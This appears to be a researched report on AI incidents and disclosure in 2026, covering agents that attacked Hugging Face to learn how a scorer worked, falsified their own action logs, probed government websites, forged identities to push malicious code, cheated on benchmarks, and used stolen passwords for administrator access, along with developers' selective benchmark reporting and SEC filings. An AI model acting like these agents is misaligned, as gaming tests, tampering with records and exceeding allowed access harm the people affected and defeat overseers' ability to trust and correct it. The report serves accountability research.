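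Wijk and colleagues added that they had counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI had meant all of them to work separately. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the number of agents was the report's biggest revelation to him.

The two reports emphasize different reasons for the attack. OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers to their test, a set of hacking problems. The agents' reasoning showed a concern that the automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's account includes this too, and adds that the effort was pointless because its scorer made no such check. Both explanations rely on what the agents wrote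 while working, which Lemieux and Abouzeid warn does not always accurately reflect why a model acted.

The outside team also found that, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified some of the internal record's entries about their own actions. RAF intelligence officers in 1940 did not have to check for tampering by the equipment they were tracking. All the falsification the team saw was on a small scale, so it probably did not affect the main findings.

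OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. That excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were also out of scope, and the team did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Unlike Quinn Emanuel's investigation of Cruise, which covered what staff knew and when, this one covered what the agents did, so the account of what OpenAI's staff knew in May comes from OpenAI alone.

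OpenAI's account is more credible because it includes facts that embarrass the company. OpenAI volunteered that a team had seen the early signs and that its monitors were not running. It also disclosed that 198 of the test's 898 problems had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the problems discussed on the message board. But Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents, and that Hugging Face's own report contained more technical evidence.

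OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report. The investigators' private version had more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They stand by their findings, but admit that concern about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. Another weakness is that the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

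According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR later called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the right to run the models and analyse their training data. METR had documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results.

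### Traces on the public internet

Developers do not control all the evidence of how their agents behave. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, searched the public records of urlquery.net, a service that checks web addresses. Its report of 23 September describes three incidents between 25 May and 21 June in which agents that could not get data in the ordinary way looked for weaknesses in the websites that held it. The sites belonged to a university library, a provider of American statistics and an Australian health agency. None of the attempts to exploit a weakness succeeded. Transluce linked two of the three incidents to OpenAI's agents because the targets, methods and timing matched.

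The same pattern appeared in the records as early as 6 March, more than six months before the report. Lemieux and Abouzeid say the data may show agent activity as early as November 2025, which they place two months before any disclosed incident. But *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates one of OpenAI's six cases to October, which would be earlier.

On 25 September OpenAI said that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several American government websites, and that it had found no sign of a compromise. The same day, Transluce reported a failed attempt, apparently by OpenAI's agents, to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. Transluce also found apparent attempts against Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June, which failed. It told the Canadian government on 28 September, 123 days after the first attempt.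 Transluce could not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, which said it was reviewing the findings.

OpenAI knows which agents are its own but decides what to publish. Transluce relies on public logs, so it can publish whatever it finds but often cannot tell whose agent was involved. In two of the investigations listed in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* for October, both the model and its operator were unknown. Another found that models from MiniMax, Z.ai's GLM series and Grok had tried to get past website restrictions during tests, but did not establish that any had succeeded. OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the chronology partly because they have disclosed more and because outsiders have looked for their agents.

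### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published something that the developers' incident reports generally lack: a denominator. Between 25 and 28 July it ran 122 cybersecurity tests. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 actions that the institute had not sanctioned. The share of runs with at least one such action was

10 ÷ 122 ≈ 8 per cent

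If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent margin of error would extend from about 4 to 14 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two in 35. That is 0.40 actions per run for Mythos 5 and 0.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol. One run could contain several actions, so the share of Mythos 5 runs with at least one may be lower than 40 per cent.

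In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to persuade the volunteer who maintained a piece of software to accept malicious code. When challenged, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The volunteer refused the code, and the institute reported no resulting harm.

The 8 per cent rate applies only to these tests and not to ordinary use of the models, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. It had also given some agents faulty instructions that left no permitted way to complete the task. Some agents with correct instructions behaved in the same way, so the fault does not explain every case. Another laboratory could repeat the tests to see whether the rate had fallen.

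Anthropic reconstructed its own incidents and reported that Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80 per cent of the repeated runs and newer models in about 30 per cent. Because the reconstruction used situations that had already gone wrong, these figures are useful for comparing models but provide little evidence of how often such situations arise. OpenAI rightly warns that its published cases "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs", so six cases in September cannot show whether its models behave better or worse than anyone else's.

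The institute also reported quickly, a week after the tests ended, even though its own faulty instructions were involved. Anthropic published its review of Mythos 5's use of false identities on 23 October, 80 days later. The review added that the model was very difficult to turn away from the attack once it had begun, even when told that it was dealing with real people. An outside organisation had already made the incident public, so the delay did not conceal it.

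### Six business days, or twelve

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September, the day after the Reuters article, that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced a voluntary procedure along with the six cases. Besides the hidden mistakes and improper notes, agents had searched for other people's access credentials and then invented earnings data, and had uploaded files to public websites. In one of the six cases, agents used an internal system as a message board, which resembled behaviour OpenAI had already described at a security conference in August.

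Under the procedure, any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment staff then place it on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. A larger investigation takes longer and has no fixed limit. Employees who think a case should be public can appeal to senior leaders if overruled by colleagues.

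The targets would have made a real difference in some of the six cases. OpenAI disclosed the search for credentials, for example, 124 days after it took place on 15 May. But the targets cannot shorten the time before anyone notices an incident. Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI has met them unless it publishes the date on which an employee flagged each case.

The slow track will generally cover complex cases involving third parties, where somebody outside OpenAI may need to act. Even if OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion on the last day of August, 17 American business days passed before Australia's prime minister made it public. That delay would have missed both targets, but they probably wouldn't have applied because the case involved a third party. OpenAI announced its procedure six days after it had notified Australia, and the intrusion was not among the six cases.

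Leaving it out has a reasonable explanation. Lehane said that OpenAI lets affected organisations decide whether to be named publicly, and otherwise publishes a general account. A victim may also need time to repair its systems before others learn of the weakness. But that is a reason to delay publication, not to delay telling the victim.

Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common disclosure standard. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure has its limits and that existing American transparency laws would not cover these events.

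In October, after Singapore asked AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, Lehane promised that OpenAI would alert affected organisations there as soon as it was confident an incident had occurred. He did not commit to a deadline, and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore's government would set one.

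## What AI developers claim their models can do

OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The opening paragraph of the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Further down, OpenAI wrote that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own safety framework, and that the version on sale would refuse to write such attacks.

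A capability claim is a public statement about what a model can or cannot do. Developers usually support it with a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. A high score helps win customers and hire engineers, while evidence of danger can lead to costly safeguards, a delayed release or regulation. A developer therefore has reason to overstate a model's useful abilities and understate its dangerous ones, although in hacking and AI research these are largely the same abilities.

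A developer's warnings about its models can also help sell them. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or promoting its products as dangerously good. Fortune (2026) reported that some observers suspected an attempt to stir up hype before the share sale. The timing is only weak evidence of that motive, because a company that sincerely feared its own technology would have said much the same. But since warnings can attract buyers, a frightening claim does not necessarily go against the developer's interest.

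### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, the foundation that created the test, ran Astra on it in two harnesses, or sets of supporting software. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

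ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six reasoning effort settings, which control how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

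The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the effort setting did. With no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter than at maximum effort in the standard harness. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

In its launch table, OpenAI put Astra's 99.9 per cent beside 7.8 per cent for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Sol's score came from the standard harness. The improvement therefore depends on which of Astra's scores goes into the comparison:

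- 99.9 ÷ 7.8 ≈ 13
- 62.7 ÷ 7.8 ≈ 8

The eightfold gain is the only like-for-like comparison, and it is large enough that OpenAI had little need for the larger figure. Although a footnote disclosed that OpenAI had run Astra in its own harness, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance", the larger figure still mixes two measures, as the American command in Vietnam did in its 1967 totals of enemy strength. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had repeated the mismatched figures.

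Nobody has published Sol's score in the adapter, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the new model. Harnesses can also greatly improve older models' results. Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2 per cent, cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia.

The 62.7 per cent figure is better for comparing companies' models, but 99.9 per cent is a better measure of what Astra can do in practice, because any developer can use the adapter's features through OpenAI's documented interface. The higher figure also matters more for safety, because someone who wanted to misuse a model would pick the harness in which it worked best. A danger test in a minimal harness could therefore make the model look safer than it is.

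OpenAI presented the result as the start of an era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize called Astra a step change but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, because the games are closed puzzles with fixed rules.

### Scores that changed after the launch

OpenAI published the launch post shortly after 2 p.m., withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with different scores. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post. The table shows her findings next to the figures now in the post. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 are Anthropic's models. FrontierMath tests very hard mathematics, and HealthBench tests medical answers.

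| Score | First version | Changed to | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks on recent software flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Fable 5.1, HealthBench | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
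| Opus 5, HealthBench | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most tests have noise of a few percentage points and that it had made fixes so that users could compare models fairly. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score.

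TNW thought the edits mostly favoured Astra, but the large ones that did are no longer in the post, and the remaining HealthBench edits help Anthropic. One edit more than doubled Sol's score in a comparison that OpenAI wanted Astra to win. Haste explains this pattern better than a plan does, although people who read the post on launch day saw a larger lead for Astra in mathematics than OpenAI now reports.

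On a small test, a few answers can cause such swings. Most of the FrontierMath percentages in OpenAI's table fit a test of 41 problems. If the test was that size, Fable 5.1's fall of almost ten points came from four problems. Outsiders cannot do the same calculation for hallucinations because, as Reuel and Hardy pointed out, OpenAI's technical document on Astra does not give the number of test items. If there were a hundred, the difference between 4 and 2 per cent would be two answers.

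OpenAI also reports each model's best score at any effort setting, which favours lucky results. Suppose that six settings are equally good and that each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of the six will then, on average, be too high by

1.27 × 4 ≈ 5 points

A standard error of 4 points is realistic. R&D World reports that Anthropic put it at 3.5 to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work. The bias from reporting the best of six settings is probably less than 5 points, because the model answers the same questions at every setting and the scores therefore share some random error. A company still gains an advantage, without misreporting anything, when it compares its best score from six settings with a competitor's single published score.

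### Three time horizons for one model

A model's task horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon on METR's set of software tasks and obtained three very different estimates.

| Treatment of cheating | Task horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
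| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same harness. It defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method. In some tasks, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. In another task, Sol extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

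A small example shows how much the treatment of cheating can change the result. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person a day. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 57 per cent if the three cheating attempts are left out. The model's horizon is shorter than a day in the first case and longer in the other two.

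METR normally counts cheating as failure, so 11.3 hours is the closest it has to an official result, but it did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so 270 hours is an extrapolation far beyond anything METR tested. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why that interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

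OpenAI could gain from either end of the range. It could use a horizon of 270 hours to advertise Sol's abilities, or one of 11 hours to help argue that Sol does not need the strictest safeguards. METR concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement. Because its own measurement had failed, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so the conclusion is less independent than it looks, though it may well be right.

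### Two coding tests that OpenAI abandoned

OpenAI twice withdrew its support from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, after checking the questions. It contains 500 faults from real open-source projects. A model receives the code and a description of the fault, writes a repair, and passes if the repair satisfies tests it cannot see. OpenAI had created this version of SWE-bench itself in 2024, using experts to remove bad tasks.

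For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent, or 82 tasks. One task's tests, for example, required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned. A model that solved every other task and none of these 82 would score

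(500 − 82) ÷ 500 ≈ 84 per cent

The best published score was then 80.9 per cent, so little of the remaining shortfall said anything about the models.

The audit also found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could recall details of some tasks or their solutions, which they must have seen in training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Unfair tests lowered the scores and memorised answers raised them, so nobody could tell whether a published score was too low or too high.

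OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but later audited that test too. By then, the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the 731 tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation.

A score of 80.3 per cent means that the best model passed about 587 tasks. Human reviewers judged 249 tasks to be broken and 482 to be sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. OpenAI's automated review found only 200 broken tasks, which would lower that minimum to 56. Some tests accepted incomplete repairs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that models cheated by copying solutions from the projects'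 histories.

OpenAI deserves credit for these audits, which discredited high scores by its own models and reported that one of them was contaminated. It gave up fairly little, though. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen by only six points in six months, so the test no longer distinguished products well. Competitors lost their high scores too, and OpenAI did not say whose models held the records. In both cases the retraction came after scores had climbed to about 80 per cent and developers had already benefited from announcing them.

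The company also had a reason to want accurate tests, because it uses benchmark results in its safety decisions. A test that rejects correct work can make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

### Outside checks since 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated o3 and reported that it scored just over 25 per cent on the FrontierMath test, when other companies' models scored less than 2 per cent. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the test and had apparently told its creator, Epoch AI, not to disclose this until the day of the demonstration. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, which differed from the one it had demonstrated, and measured about 10 per cent.

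The same month, Meta denied accusations that it had artificially boosted Llama 4's results. LMArena, a website that ranks models by which of two answers visitors prefer, had ranked a version of Llama 4 that the public could not download. Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said that the company had "fudged" the results.

Even a small advantage matters in such a ranking. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that in March 2026 the top four companies on the site were within 25 points of each other, with Anthropic at 1,503 and OpenAI at 1,481. Under the usual formula for these ratings, a lead of 22 points means that voters prefer the higher-rated model in

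1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−22/400)) ≈ 53 per cent

of comparisons. A version tuned to please three more voters in every hundred could rise from fourth place to first.

Developers still test something other than the everyday product, but they now disclose more about what they tested, and a careful reader can find it in the small print. OpenAI says in its launch post that it ran its models in a research environment or through its programming interface, and that ChatGPT may give slightly different results. In 2025 critics had to discover such differences for themselves. Testers have also adapted. ARC Prize will now publish results from both harnesses, and Artificial Analysis has added more private tests to make its rankings harder to game.

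Outside scores are sometimes higher than the developer's own. A draft that OpenAI sent to reporters before the launch gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 per cent. ARC Prize measured 99.9 per cent, and OpenAI changed its post to match. But ARC Prize also measured 98.6 per cent at maximum effort, so OpenAI may have replaced that score with the best of the six results.

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) says in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it reproduced OpenAI's reported scores for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro. This shows that the scores were attainable, but the check was not blind. CAIS was using OpenAI's figures to validate its own setup, and anyone doing that keeps looking for faults until the numbers agree. The agreement also does not show whether the tasks were sound.

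Two companies can report the same score without having measured it separately. OpenAI and Anthropic both give 52.6 per cent for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench-Science and 22.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini notes that companies usually take competitors' scores from published leaderboards, so both are probably reporting the same measurements. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures for Fable 5 differ, at 21.4 and 24.7 per cent, but by less than the standard error.

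Astra did less well in independent tests than OpenAI's selection of results suggested. On Artificial Analysis's general index, Astra scored 61, about the same as Sol and well behind Fable 5.1. OpenAI included this result in its table. On Artificial Analysis's coding index, Fable 5.1 led with 70 to Astra's 67. OpenAI's table leaves Fable 5.1's coding score blank, perhaps because Anthropic had released the model only two days earlier.

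### How much AI research Claude leads

The claims with the most at stake concern AI that builds better AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks may not reflect how far real research has been automated, and proposes measures such as the share of research spending that goes on capital. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly argues that the effect on AI development can be seen only with evidence from inside the companies, which outsiders do not have.

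On 17 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale behind the figure, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic used its own models to rate Slack messages and other internal records on this scale, and found no work at AL5.

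Telling AL3 from AL4 takes judgement, and much of the work lies near the boundary. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, so at least 64 per cent was at AL3. If another rater moved one in ten of those AL3 tasks up a level, the share above AL3 would rise from 26 per cent to about 32. The rise since February is too large for borderline ratings alone to explain, provided that Anthropic rated both months in the same way.

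The index also measures who does the work rather than how fast it gets done. Suppose that 26 per cent of the work took no time at all and the rest took as long as before. The whole would then go faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

For the pace to double, the other 74 per cent would also have to go about one and a half times as fast. The index is therefore compatible with Anthropic's finding of no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, which it reported the same month in a system card, a document of test results and safety findings for a model. The Decoder reports that human code review had become the new bottleneck at the company.

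Anthropic has an interest in making rapid automation sound exciting in a blog post before a share sale, but in a risk report it has to argue that its models do not yet make automated research dangerous. METR reviewed that argument in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) and doubted the survey evidence, because its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it, in which case the absence of work at AL5 is not very reassuring.

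In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the 81-page system card does not mention this. The omission may be an oversight, but readers concerned about self-improving AI would look for this information in the system card.

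Kirgis and colleagues also ran an independent trial. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing credit. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent. In dozens of rounds of revision, their own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.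 A repeat of one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol went much the same way.

The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers is also a very small sample, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. But the scores were so low that bias probably didn't change the verdict.

The trial is consistent with Anthropic's index, because at AL4 a person chooses the task and supervises it, whereas the agents in the trial had to decide which experiments were worth doing. A company whose research is largely engineering could truthfully say that Claude leads a quarter of it, even if Claude could not produce one publishable paper alone. Readers who take "leads research" to mean that Claude decides what to study will overestimate what it has done.

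### Tests that nobody else can run

Many of OpenAI's scores come from tests that only OpenAI can run, including Astra's results in design, data science, database migration and medicinal chemistry. All six alignment results in the launch table, which concern whether the model stays within its instructions, also come from OpenAI's own tests. Only one of the six includes competitors. Astra misbehaved in 2.4 per cent of cases in that test, and the best Claude model in 9.5 per cent. OpenAI's description of Astra as the world's most aligned model therefore relies on a single internal comparison with three models from one rival company.

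Outsiders cannot use a public test to check a developer's score unless they can get the same model. OpenAI obtained Astra's 100 per cent score on ExploitBench with the model's safeguards switched off. A customer who repeated the test would find that the model refuses the tasks, and could not tell whether OpenAI's score was right.

Outsiders also cannot see the benchmark runs that companies choose not to publish. AI developers do not have to register these runs as drug companies register trials, so nobody else knows how many attempts preceded a published score. Kirgis and colleagues see the same problem with AI-written papers that pass peer review, because a developer can submit many and announce only the one that a conference accepts.

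Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators verify its key measures. The evaluators will have access to internal systems and data comparable to what employees have, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. They could then rate a sample of the work themselves and check whether they also get 26 per cent.

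Outside evaluators with access to a developer's non-public information may not be free to publish conclusions that differ from the developer's. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's account. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

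## What developers must report and what reaches the public

Companies whose shares trade in the United States must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, found that these filings identify almost no AI failures, even though companies can be sued or fined for false statements in them.

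The researchers started with the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from news reports. They could link 307 of its 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 to one of 21 listed American companies. For each of these incidents, they searched the company's filings from the following 12 months and recorded the most specific mention.

| Most specific mention in the filings | Incidents | Share |
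|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the technology or the kind of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Two of the seven incidents in the first two rows were very expensive. Zillow took charges of about $304 million to close a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise. The other five mostly involved lawsuits or investigations. The filings identified none of the 70 incidents of misinformation or harmful content and none of the 57 errors by generative AI.

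The general language was often only loosely related to what had happened. It matched both the technology and the harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of the two in the other 194.

The search probably missed little. The researchers read every relevant filing in full for 40 of the incidents with no specific mention and found none they had overlooked. That result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 7 per cent. At that rate, the filings would mention about 22 incidents that the search missed, bringing the total with a specific mention to 29 of 307, or 9 per cent.

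All 307 incidents were already public, so the study does not show that anyone concealed them. It excludes private companies, which then included OpenAI and Anthropic, and any failure the press did not report.

### Warning of a harm and reporting one

A filing may warn investors about a kind of harm without mentioning any particular case. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies had given even such general warnings. They sorted incidents from three public databases and warnings from SEC filings into the same 24 types of risk, then compared the two. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the event. AI models did most of the sorting, and a human coder who checked samples of 100 largely agreed with the results.

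In half of the cases (950), the company named that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. In 845 cases, the company named the risk both times. Companies added the risk after the incident in only 99 cases.

The two studies used different definitions of disclosure, which is why one found that 98 per cent of incidents went without substantive disclosure and the other found 50 per cent.

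| What counts as disclosure | Study | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| The filing describes the incident | Chincholikar and Chawla | 1.3% |
| The company reports the incident in a filing | Allmendinger and colleagues | 1.7% |
| The filing matches both technology and harm, or is more specific | Chincholikar and Chawla | 30% |
| The filing names the same type of risk | Allmendinger and colleagues | 50% |
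| The filing mentions any harm from AI | Allmendinger and colleagues | 74% |
| The filing names either the technology or the kind of harm | Chincholikar and Chawla | 93% |

The studies nearly agree on the question they share, which is whether the company reported the event. A company could therefore truthfully claim to have warned investors about most of its incidents even though it had reported almost none of them.

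Allmendinger and colleagues match incidents to company filings by type of risk, which is a generous test. For example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024, and they count this as covered because the filings of Google's parent company, Alphabet, already warned of that type of risk. In a sample of 94 covered incidents, almost half of the matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

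The results also vary greatly with who is harmed. Filings named the type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as crashes and security flaws, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation. In the same month as the Gemini incident, changes to Google's search results cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent, and Alphabet's filings contained no warning about that kind of harm.

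The share of incidents without any matching warning fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. Companies mostly added their warnings at around the same time, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Of the 972 times a company first named a type of risk, only 6 per cent came within a year after it had an incident of that type. The companies seem to have been responding to general concern about AI more than to their own failures.

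### Why silence can be lawful

American securities law requires companies to disclose what is material, meaning what a reasonable investor would probably consider important in deciding whether to buy, sell or hold a share. For an event that may or may not happen, courts consider both its probability and its size. If an incident has a one in ten chance of leading to a $50 million fine, the expected cost is $5 million. That is half the annual profit of a firm that earns $10 million a year, but only 0.005% of the annual profit of one that earns $100 billion.

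The same failure can be material at a small company and immaterial at a large one. In May 2026 a regional bank in Pennsylvania discovered that an employee had put customers' names, birth dates and Social Security numbers into an unauthorised AI application. The bank took two days to decide that this was material, according to Intelligize's *Shadow AI Lands on the SEC’s Radar*. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* says a ransomware attack may not be material if the company is large and rich enough to withstand it.

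The biggest companies probably leave some risks out of their filings because of their size. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72. The materiality test also excludes harm to anyone except investors, unless that harm leads to a fine, a lawsuit or lost sales for the company. An AI system that wrongly denies someone a loan can lead to a lawsuit, but hardly anyone can sue over a general decline in the quality of news.

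The law also treats silence differently from misleading statements. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the main anti-fraud rule, although the SEC can still act against one. But a company may mislead investors if it says a risk "could" occur when it already has. The SEC settled charges of this kind with Facebook, Pearson and Altaba (formerly Yahoo). American courts disagree about how far this principle extends, and the Supreme Court left the question open in 2024.

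In January 2026, Meta warned investors that its AI agents exposed it to attacks through deceptive instructions. From April, hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to give them control of other people's Instagram accounts. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, Meta revised its warning without acknowledging that such an attack had happened. They do not accuse Meta of breaking the law, and a company of its size could argue that the episode was immaterial.

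Evidence from American mines suggests that repeating public information in a filing can be useful. Christensen and three other accounting researchers found in 2017 that injuries fell after mine owners had to include their safety records in financial reports, even though those records were already public. Citations by government inspectors also fell, which suggests that mines weren't simply reporting fewer of their injuries, as some employers do in their injury logs.

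### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public for the first time has less freedom to withhold information. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue without proving intent if the company's registration statement leaves out a material fact that the rules required. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its statement, called an S-1, on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026) and filed the public version in late October.

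The S-1 describes break-ins by four of Anthropic's models during cybersecurity tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. One model, stuck on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to someone else's system. It then collected more passwords, changed settings and opened an individual's personal data. Anthropic notified all the victims, according to the filing, which does not identify them.

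These incidents, which NDTV calls previously undisclosed, are almost certainly the four that Anthropic had already announced in July and September, since the number and the configuration error are the same. Chincholikar and Chawla's standard would put the filing in the top row, with the 1.3 per cent.

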